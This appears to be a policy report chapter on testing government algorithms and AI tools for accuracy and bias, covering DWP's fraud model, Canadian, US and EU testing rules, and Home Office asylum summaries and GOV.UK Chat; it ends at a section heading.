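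### What it left out and what DWP withheld

Age was the only protected characteristic in the assessment. Claimants can answer optional questions about ethnicity and other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had done so, and DWP thought the results would be unreliable. It therefore reported no results for ethnicity, sex or disability. DWP also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

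A Dutch case suggests how an agency could test for bias without holding data on ethnicity. The student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used course type, age and distance to the parents' home, and DUO held no data on ethnic background. In 2024 the nonprofit Algorithm Audit obtained group totals covering about 300,000 students from the national statistics office and found that DUO had checked students with a non-European migration background more often than others. DWP could ask whether other government records would allow a similar comparison without giving its officials or the model data on any individual's ethnicity.

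DWP resisted publishing what it knew about the model. It planned to extend the model beyond a pilot without having published an equality analysis, according to *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*, by the legal charity Public Law Project. The charity's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* notes that the department later stated only that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns. The charity then used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page analysis, which showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP also went to court to keep details of the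 model's data risks secret. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee pressed for publication, and the July 2025 assessment was the first detailed one that DWP released.

DWP's public transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, followed in December 2025. In it, the department withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often the model is used. There is a case for some secrecy, since fraudsters could adapt to a published list of inputs, but it is harder to see how they would benefit from knowing how many people the model refers or how often it is wrong.

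The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that DWP showed IMA staff classified information, which assured them that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version was still biased against foreigners. DWP's own figures show that its model refers foreign nationals more than twice as often. The IMA may have seen evidence that explains this gap, but outsiders cannot check it, which was the Dutch court's complaint about SyRI.

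In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and what the outcomes were by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true of a model that refers requests for advances to an official, but the reply included none of the figures the MP had asked for.

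DWP is now testing another model, which would choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) provides a baseline: 20% of the claims reviewed under the existing scheme in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24% that DWP had expected. If a smaller share of the claims chosen by the new model are incorrect, the model adds nothing. DWP could mix those claims with randomly chosen ones and hide from reviewers which are which, as it does with advances. It could also decide, before it sees the results, how large a gap between groups would stop the roll-out.

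## 2019 to 2026: rules that make testing a condition of use

No British rule requires DWP to decide in advance which test result would stop its new model. Canada and the United States have made testing a condition of using many tools, and the EU has passed a law that will do the same from December 2027. But none of these rules sets a maximum error rate or a maximum acceptable gap between groups. They mostly leave the people who built the tool, or who want to use it, to judge whether its results are good enough.

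### Three sets of rules

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The American rule is M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The EU AI Act (2024) covers "high-risk" uses in listed fields, including biometrics, policing, migration and access to essential services such as benefits.

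| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The department, with an expert review above the lowest level | The agency, with a review by a colleague who did not develop the tool | Mainly the developer |
| On what data | Not specified | The agency's choice, reflecting expected real-world outcomes | Data representative of the people affected |
| Against which measure | Unintended bias, with no figure | Expected benefits and risks, with no figure | Metrics and thresholds that the developer sets beforehand |
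| Who may waive it | No general waiver | The agency's own chief AI officer | A national authority, in exceptional cases |
| What is published | The assessment and the expert review, or a summary of it | A yearly inventory and summaries of waivers | A database entry, which stays closed to the public for policing and migration |
| On failure | Whatever measures the Treasury Board finds appropriate | The agency must stop using the tool | The deployer must suspend a tool that appears to put people's rights at risk |

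### Canada's questionnaire

Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department first answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The score puts the system at one of four levels, from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. From the second level up, an expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and at the highest level, the Treasury Board must also approve the system.

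The clause on bias is looser. Before launch, the department must develop "processes" for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. The directive does not specify which groups to compare, how many cases to use or what to do if results differ between groups. The department can pay a contractor to act as the expert reviewer.

When a department licenses private software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test it, or have outsiders test it, for an audit or investigation. A Canadian department would therefore find it harder to cite a supplier's secrecy, as South Wales Police did in *Bridges*.

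These terms come from the April 2023 version. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to improve testing and monitoring and to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

### The American label

An American agency must test high-impact AI before deploying it and write an impact assessment. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency must test it from outside, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. The assessment must cover the effects of both using the tool and not using it. An official then signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their existing tools comply or stop using them.

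M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum. M-24-10 required real-world testing and independent evaluation before deployment, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. M-25-21 kept much of this but covers fewer tools. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains that the old requirements applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. A risk score that an official reads alongside other evidence can significantly influence a decision without being its principal basis.

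An agency can avoid the requirements in several ways. Its chief AI officer may waive one for a particular tool if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them. Finally, OMB presumes that some uses, such as biometric identification, are high-impact, but an official can determine in writing that a particular tool is not. The agency should publish a summary of that decision too, but has to send it to OMB only if OMB asks.

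### What agencies did with it

Agencies have to list their AI systems in a public inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 edition. Agencies reported that testing was established for 45 of them and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. A blank does not prove that nobody tested the system. These entries largely predate the deadline, and some of the systems were not yet in use. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information.

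The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security (DHS), had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop.

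Agencies rarely used waivers. The one FedScoop describes, at the Department of Energy, covered a document search tool that the department had classed as not high-impact, so it presumably didn't need a waiver. The small number of waivers is not good evidence of compliance, because reclassifying a tool involves less scrutiny than waiving a requirement. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses that April. Across the government, Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the tool was not a principal basis for a decision. Agencies upgraded eight other uses.

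DHS updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS's border agency had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier list of safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence plate tool as a pilot, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. Under M-25-21, calling a tool a pilot can remove most of the obligation to test it, whereas in *Bridges* calling a deployment a trial did not reduce the duty to look for bias.

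In August 2026 the government's personnel office applied the "principal basis" argument to hiring, advising agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes the office's explanation that the official's review supplies "the decision's own justification". *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls a similar defence at DHS a fallacy.

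Froude has the better case, at least until an agency has measured how independent its reviewers are. By the personnel office's reasoning, the UK visa streaming tool might have needed no testing at all, since the Home Office always said that officials assessed the evidence themselves. OMB's memorandum also states that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

DHS went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026. It bans some uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide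 policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply to high-impact tools, but the department's own bans have less protection.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for most of the testing. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its developer must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and examine the data for possible bias. For most of the listed uses, developers certify their own compliance. Before deploying the system, a public body must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes who will be affected, how the tool could harm them, who will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. As with a data protection assessment, the body could write it without running the tool.

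These duties, which include the rights assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in fields such as biometrics, migration and essential services. Many older tools will have longer, because the 2024 text set an August 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities already used.

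The postponement was partly meant to ensure that companies had the technical standards and guidelines they needed before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is a reasonable concern for a developer who has to choose metrics and prove they are suitable, but a weaker reason for a welfare agency to wait, since Amsterdam compared wrongful flags between groups without any European standard.

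The Omnibus also makes some testing easier. Its changes include a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Britain's guidance and proposals

British guidance is in some ways stricter than these foreign rules. The College of Policing expects police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, which M-25-21 does not require of American agencies. But both this and the government's framework for testing AI are only guidance, and a body that ignores either faces no direct penalty.

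Central government departments must also publish an algorithmic transparency record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. This is government policy rather than a statutory duty, and it does not bind police forces. DWP published the record for its advances model only after the model had been live for more than three years.

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed stronger rules for the police. The Home Office said it would make clear that any technology used in law enforcement must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee police use of technology and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. A statutory code of practice would set standards for every force.

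None of this is law yet. In its 2026 response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office says only that the government "intends to introduce" the framework and the oversight body. The framework would also cover other public bodies that use biometrics, but apparently not a benefits risk score like DWP's. The announcement doesn't specify how large a bias test must be or how large a gap between groups is acceptable, so the code will have to settle both.

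### What waiting for a test costs

Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management, argues that agencies may be harming the efficiency and quality of federal hiring by not adopting AI. Brookings, which favours stronger transparency, also lists a risk-averse culture among the things that slow adoption. The Home Office makes a similar case for facial recognition. It says police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, seven of whom they arrested for breaching their conditions. If the force had waited another year for a test, it might have missed those seven, but it would also have avoided the 79 stops that led to no such arrest.

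The cost of delay can be set against the cost of deploying a faulty tool. Leaving aside the price of the test itself, testing first does more good than harm if:

q × c × H × M > (1 − q) × B × D

Here q is the chance that the tool is seriously faulty, c is the chance that the test would catch the fault, H is the monthly harm from a faulty tool, and M is the number of months before somebody would otherwise stop it. B is the monthly benefit of a good tool, and D is the delay in months.

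Suppose the test takes three months, always catches the fault, and a faulty tool would otherwise run for three years. If a good tool does as much good each month as a faulty one does harm, testing is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds about 8%. If the test catches only half of all faults, that threshold rises to 14%. Three years is a modest assumption, since the visa streaming tool ran for five and the Dutch benefits model used citizenship for about as long.

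The answer changes when the benefits are large. If a good tool's monthly benefit is ten times a faulty tool's monthly harm, a test that always catches the fault is worth the wait only when the chance of a fault exceeds about 45%. The child protection score that Grimon and Mills studied could be such a case. But nobody knew how much good it did until their trial, and an agency that favors a tool will tend to overestimate its benefits.

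American agencies have meanwhile adopted AI quickly despite the rules. Brookings reports that the number of uses in the inventory rose by 69% in 2025, although clearer reporting instructions probably explain part of the increase. Only about 12% of those uses were high-impact and therefore subject to the testing requirement, so any slowdown it caused would have affected the tools most likely to affect people's rights.

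A more serious complaint about cost is that an agency may pay for paperwork without getting a useful test. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the DHS inventory should not be "a box-checking exercise". An entry of "testing established" looks the same whether the agency tested a tool on 20 cases or 20,000. Canada's requirement to publish the expert review gives outsiders something to criticise, which the American inventory seldom does. Once an agency had run a test, publishing the error rates for each group and the number of people tested would cost little.

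### Testing what some people want banned

Some opponents of facial recognition want it stopped rather than better tested. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Big Brother Watch, Liberty and five other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned use of live facial recognition. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, describes the technology as mass surveillance that treats everyone as a suspect. Lower error rates would not answer this objection, because an accurate system would still scan everyone who walks past.

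For these groups, the risk of a testing rule is that it can turn an argument about whether police should scan crowds at all into one about error rates, which the police may well win. Once the law requires a test, a force that passes will probably treat the result as permission to scan.

The danger is real, but refusing to test would not remove it. South Wales Police scanned crowds for years without a proper test of bias, and the public knows how unequally the national database search treats Black women only because NPL measured it. The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a short list of serious purposes, and separately regulates the uses that remain. Test results can help a legislature decide which uses to allow, but the legislature still has to make that decision.

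### The threshold reversal under each rule

Police chiefs tightened the threshold on the national database search to reduce a bias that NPL had measured, then loosened it a month later, in 2024. Rules that apply only before launch would not have covered this reversal, because the search had been running for about a decade.

Canada's directive might not have applied either, since a search that gives detectives a lead is not obviously an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that a significant modification calls for a new impact assessment. The reversal would be hard to call minor, because the threshold made a large difference to how many searches returned a possible match. If the directive did apply, the police would have had to publish a new assessment. Publication would have revealed the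 reversal more than a year earlier, but the directive would not have forbidden it.

Under M-25-21, a police agency could have argued that the search was not high-impact because a match is only intelligence and therefore not the principal basis for any action. If the search had counted as high-impact, the agency would have had to reduce the risk adequately or stop using the search. But the memorandum does not define "adequate", and the chiefs' complaint about lost leads closely resembles the "unacceptable impediment" that justifies a waiver, which the agency's own chief AI officer could have granted. The officer would still have had to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, whereas the British police told neither the public nor the data protection regulator.

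The EU AI Act would have come closest to stopping the reversal, had its duties been in force. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, so setting the threshold below a minimum given in those instructions would be a breach. But many facial recognition products let the user choose the setting. The deployer must also suspend a system and alert the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use puts fundamental rights at risk. Police chiefs who had read NPL's results would have found it hard to deny having such a reason, but they could have argued that the officers' checks dealt with the risk.

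Britain's proposed duty to test for bias would not by itself have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test and the police had its results. The watchdog could have helped if the code of practice had set rules for it to enforce. For example, the code could require forces to report a bad result to the watchdog and get its approval before loosening a setting they had tightened to reduce bias. The November announcement mentions neither requirement. Without them, a force could test its software, find a bias, repeat the reversal and still comply with the duty.

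## 2023 to 2026: trials of language models in government work

British public bodies began trying out language models with staff and the public in 2023, and they have published more about these trials than about most earlier tools. The trials mostly measured time saved and user satisfaction. They seldom measured whether a faulty summary or answer led to a wrong result for the person concerned, which for an asylum seeker could mean removal to a country where they face persecution.

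### Two tools for asylum officials

Officials who decide asylum claims work from interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office tried one tool that summarises the transcript and another that searches the department's notes on applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, in which some officials used a tool and a comparison group worked as before.

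| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Cases logged with / without the tool | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

Officials who had the summaries spent 32% less time reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. But officials logged their own times, and the evaluation does not mention assigning them to groups at random, so those given the tool may already have been faster. The survey also covered very few people, and the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were only six officials.

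Specialists read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials could see them. This protected applicants, but the pilot could not then show what officials do with a faulty summary.

The Home Office put a sample of decisions from both groups through its usual quality check. A similar share passed in each group, and the department concluded that the tools had not affected decision quality. It did not publish the sample size. In the year to March 2025, checkers using the same system marked 7% of asylum decisions as wrong, according to figures in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). If the summaries had doubled the error rate to 14%, the pilot would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the increase, even if checkers had reviewed every logged case. About 300 cases in each group would have raised the chance to 80%, so the pilot mainly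 lacked cases in the comparison group.

The check was also unreliable. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the quality standard. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers reviewed the checks on decisions, they found only 38% satisfactory.

Evaluators interviewed 11 officials to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None thought the summary had influenced a decision. People are poor judges of what influences their decisions, so an experiment like the one described for the visa tool's colour ratings would have provided better evidence.

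The case for these tools is that asylum decisions were already poor. A Home Office team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum in 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence. A tool that saves half an hour of reading could give an official more time for the difficult parts of a claim. But the pilots did not record what officials did with the time. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, so officials may have spent any time saved on more cases.

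### After the rollout

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely afterwards and then evaluating them on a larger scale. All asylum officials had the policy search tool by July 2025, and the summary tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week before the launch, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris 2026, *Asylum*) still gave the pilot's 9% as the error rate.

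*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaigners at the Open Rights Group, draws on later figures from parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. The group says both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

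The Open Rights Group contrasts these rates with the pilot's 9%, but the two tests used different rules for failing a summary. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or missing information. Under the newer rule, quoted in Illingworth's (2026) *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails if it is not useful for understanding the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on this measure cannot make it fail. The tool may therefore be no worse than in the pilot, and the 22% may not include some of the most harmful omissions.

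The group also objects that specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries, based on its estimate of 70,000 cases in those months. The small share matters little for estimating the overall failure rate. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%, and that range would be about the same if there had been only 7,000 cases. But 203 summaries are too few to show whether failures are more common for applicants of a particular nationality.

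The more important change since the pilot is that specialists no longer screen every summary before officials use it. If every case gets a summary and 15% are unfit, officials receive roughly 2,600 unfit summaries a month. As a safeguard, the Home Office requires officials to read all the evidence anyway. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, so officials save time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This is slightly overstated, because an official who has already read a transcript can use the summary as a refresher, as some did in the pilot. Even so, the Home Office can't promise the full saving if officials read all the evidence.

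The policy search tool now gets less checking than the summaries. In a second answer in April, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) said that experts were still testing the tool. By August that testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In Tuckett's July 2025 survey, 52% of the 138 officials who rated the AI tools they had used agreed that the information was accurate and relevant.

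The Open Rights Group found that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The summaries may not be the cause, since staffing and the mix of cases also change, but ministers cannot cite faster decisions overall as evidence that the tools work.

The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants that officials use the tools, and applicants do not see the summaries, so the person most likely to notice a missing fact cannot correct it. The campaigners commissioned a legal opinion, which they describe in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. In it, barristers advised that not telling applicants is probably unlawful. No court has ruled on the question. The borders inspectorate has asked the campaigners for more information as it plans next year's inspections, according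 to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### Changing one fact and comparing the summaries

The asylum pilots were too small to compare outcomes across most groups of applicants. There is a cheaper way to look for bias in summaries, and it needs no applicants at all. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used it on social workers' notes about older people in one London council. Another public body could copy the method in four steps:

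1. Take real case notes and discard any that would describe a different situation if the person's gender changed, such as a note about a mastectomy or domestic violence.
2. Make a copy of each note with only the gender changed, and check that the two versions match sentence by sentence.
3. Run both versions through the tool, at several summary lengths.
4. Count how often the summaries of each version mention health problems, disability and so on. The notes differ only in gender, so any consistent difference comes from the tool.

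Rickman's test applies a definition called counterfactual fairness, under which a tool treats a person fairly if changing only their gender, race or similar characteristic would not change its output. The final set contained 617 pairs of notes. Four models summarised both notes in each pair at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two were older models included for comparison.

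Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma did, as these word counts show.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In its summary of one note, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. Given the same note with the gender changed, it described the woman as independent and able to manage her personal care. Gemma mostly omitted details about women rather than inventing them. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had invented one.

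The average difference was modest, with about 5% more physical health terms for men. But care managers read summaries one at a time, and in some the gap was large enough to change how urgent a case looked. It is unknown whether this would change the care people receive, because no care managers took part. Rickman thinks an in-person assessment would weaken first impressions but probably not eliminate them. To find out, a council could randomly give care managers one version or the other and ask how much care they would allocate.

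The method has some weaknesses. Rickman used Llama 3 to tidy the notes and change the gender, which may have made them easier for Llama 3 to summarise consistently, so the finding of no bias in Llama 3 deserves a second check. The notes were also short, at 200 to 500 words. The results apply only to the model versions tested. Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. That is a fair point, but it also means a council should rerun the comparison whenever its supplier changes the model.

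Asylum interviews would be harder to alter, because gender and nationality can be central to a claim. A tester could instead give the same facts in fluent and in halting English, and check whether the tool omits more from one version.

### The staged tests of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance, went through far more testing than the asylum tools. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the early stages in 2023. Colleagues first tried to break the system, then a dozen users tested it, and then the team invited 1,000. Nearly 70% found it useful, but the team wrote that some answers fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK needs and that a few contained made-up information, as the magazine GPSJ reported.

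The team responded by setting criteria for a good answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six, including that an answer must stick to the guidance the system has retrieved. Two public pilots followed, first with 10,136 people on the web and then with 641 in the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy, as judged by subject experts and automated tools, rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. All 508 recorded attempts during the pilots to trick the system into giving harmful or inappropriate answers failed.

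The AI chatbot went live in the GOV.UK app in May 2026, running on Anthropic's Claude models. The app then had 563,000 registered users, who have to opt in to use the chatbot, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

Some of the figures are weaker than they look. The survey that found 73% of app users considered it useful and 64% were satisfied appears to have had only 45 responses, which would make those groups 33 and 29 people. The system answered 88% of questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, nine got an inaccurate one and 12 got none. The team says inaccurate answers often covered only part of a question, but a partial answer could still do harm if it omits the deadline for a claim.

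The team published no comparison with people who searched GOV.UK in the usual way, and no follow-up of what users did next. The work was still careful, as each stage exposed faults that the team worked on before the next. Under official guidance, testing should be in proportion to a tool's likely impact. But more than 10,000 users tested the chatbot that explains public guidance over two and a half years, while at most 60 officials used the tool that summarises asylum interviews in each of two eight-week phases.

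### A good model and a poor result

GOV.UK Chat's 90% is a score for its answers, and a good answer does not guarantee that the user ends up with the right information. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in which 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what to do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recounts that the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These people did no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

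Such a fall can happen without the model getting worse at medicine. As an invented example, suppose users describe the problem well enough 70% of the time, the model is then right 95% of the time, and users pick out and accept the right suggestion half the time. Users would then end up with the right answer in about 33% of cases. A test on complete, well-written questions measures only the second of these steps, how often the model is right.

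The same could happen with GOV.UK Chat. A user who forgets to mention being self-employed may get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to them. The team has since made the system ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. This should help, but a user can leave out an important fact without making the question look ambiguous.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, and newer models may get more information from their users. Recent evidence is mixed. In a 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health responded to more than half of emergencies by advising care within a day or two instead of an immediate hospital visit. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes the interpretation of that result. It reran a subset of the cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, and varied the question format. The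 models underrated the urgency of 16.7% to 50% of emergencies, depending on the format.

That subset had only four emergency cases, so the percentages are rough. But a deployer could make the same model look three times safer by choosing a different question format. Both studies used written cases and no human users, so neither shows whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. Such a trial can also measure how often staff repeat the chatbot's mistakes. The asylum pilot could not measure this because specialists had removed the faulty summaries.

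### The match that never took place

Trials of approved tools do not cover tools that staff start using on their own. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham followed the advice of West Midlands Police and barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The force's report to the group cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

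The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reviewed the advice for the home secretary. It found other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. Guildford retired that month.

The force could have tested Copilot for this job in an afternoon. Staff could have asked it about past trouble at matches involving 50 clubs whose records they already knew, and counted the events it made up. They could also have looked up the West Ham fixture. But the inspectorate's finding suggests that testing the software would not have been enough, because people who want a particular answer are less likely to check a fact that supports it, whatever its source.

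The Home Office does not permit Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the inspectors' survey, 38 of 252 officials reported using AI tools other than the two approved ones, though not necessarily in ways the rules forbid. The pilot's error rate does not cover letters written with the help of these tools.

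### Following a case to its end

Time and satisfaction are easy to measure because staff and users can report them the same day, but a wrong refusal of asylum may come to light only months later, on appeal. The Home Office already has some data on wrong refusals. In 2024 it withdrew some refusals before a tribunal could hear the appeal, 74% of them because the decision was incorrect or partly flawed. But Tuckett reports that the department could not give asylum teams data on appeal outcomes after it changed its case system. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

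With that data, the Home Office could compare how often refusals made with and without a summary are overturned on appeal. The easiest way would have been to introduce the summary tool office by office in random order, but every office now has it. The department could still withhold summaries in a random share of new cases, which would add about 23 minutes of officials' time to each of those cases.

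Appeals reveal only the wrongful refusals that people manage to challenge. To find wrongful grants and unchallenged wrongful refusals, specialists would have to decide a sample of claims again from the full transcript, without seeing the summary or the original decision. The Home Office has said it will publish updated evaluations of both tools. If these again report only minutes saved and staff confidence, they will not show whether more people are getting the wrong decision.

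## 2025 to 2026: the evidence to require, and whether it carries over to frontier models

The Home Office has promised updated evaluations of its asylum tools and could decide now what they should contain. The cases since 2013 suggest nine kinds of evidence that a public body should have before it relies on a tool. The table pairs each kind with a case where it was missing or too weak.

| Evidence to require | The case behind it |
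|---|---|
| A defined task, compared with present practice | The GOV.UK Chat team published no comparison with people who searched the site as usual |
| Results for the exact version and settings | Essex Police took a threshold for Corsight from a test of NeoFace |
| Inputs like the real ones | NPL tested the national database search on sharp photographs, but police also search with CCTV stills |
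| Error rates for each group, with margins of error | NPL called NeoFace equitable after it had wrongly flagged only seven people |
| Tests of staff as well as software | London officers trusted alerts and stopped the wrong person 14 times out of 22 |
| Effects on the person | The Dutch benefits office could demand €11,520 back over a €100 shortfall |
| A stopping rule fixed in advance | Police chiefs tightened a threshold to reduce bias, then loosened it a month later |
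| Independent, published results | DWP found large disparities in its advances model and resisted releasing them |
| A new test after each change | Amsterdam corrected its model, then found on real applicants that the bias had reversed |

The list includes no pass mark, because the acceptable error rate depends on what the tool is used for and how often staff make errors without it.

Much of this applies unchanged to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. When one of them writes a case summary, a public body can still follow the case to its end, watch what officials do with the output, set a stopping rule and publish the results. Comparing groups is easier in one respect, because testers can use paired case notes, as Rickman did, while tests of facial recognition on crowds have no equivalent.

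Testing the staff matters more as models improve. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Anthropic's newest public model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. An official who has learned to look for made-up references could easily fail to notice that a summary, though every sentence in it is true, gives the decisive medical letter only half a line.

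### One model, many tasks

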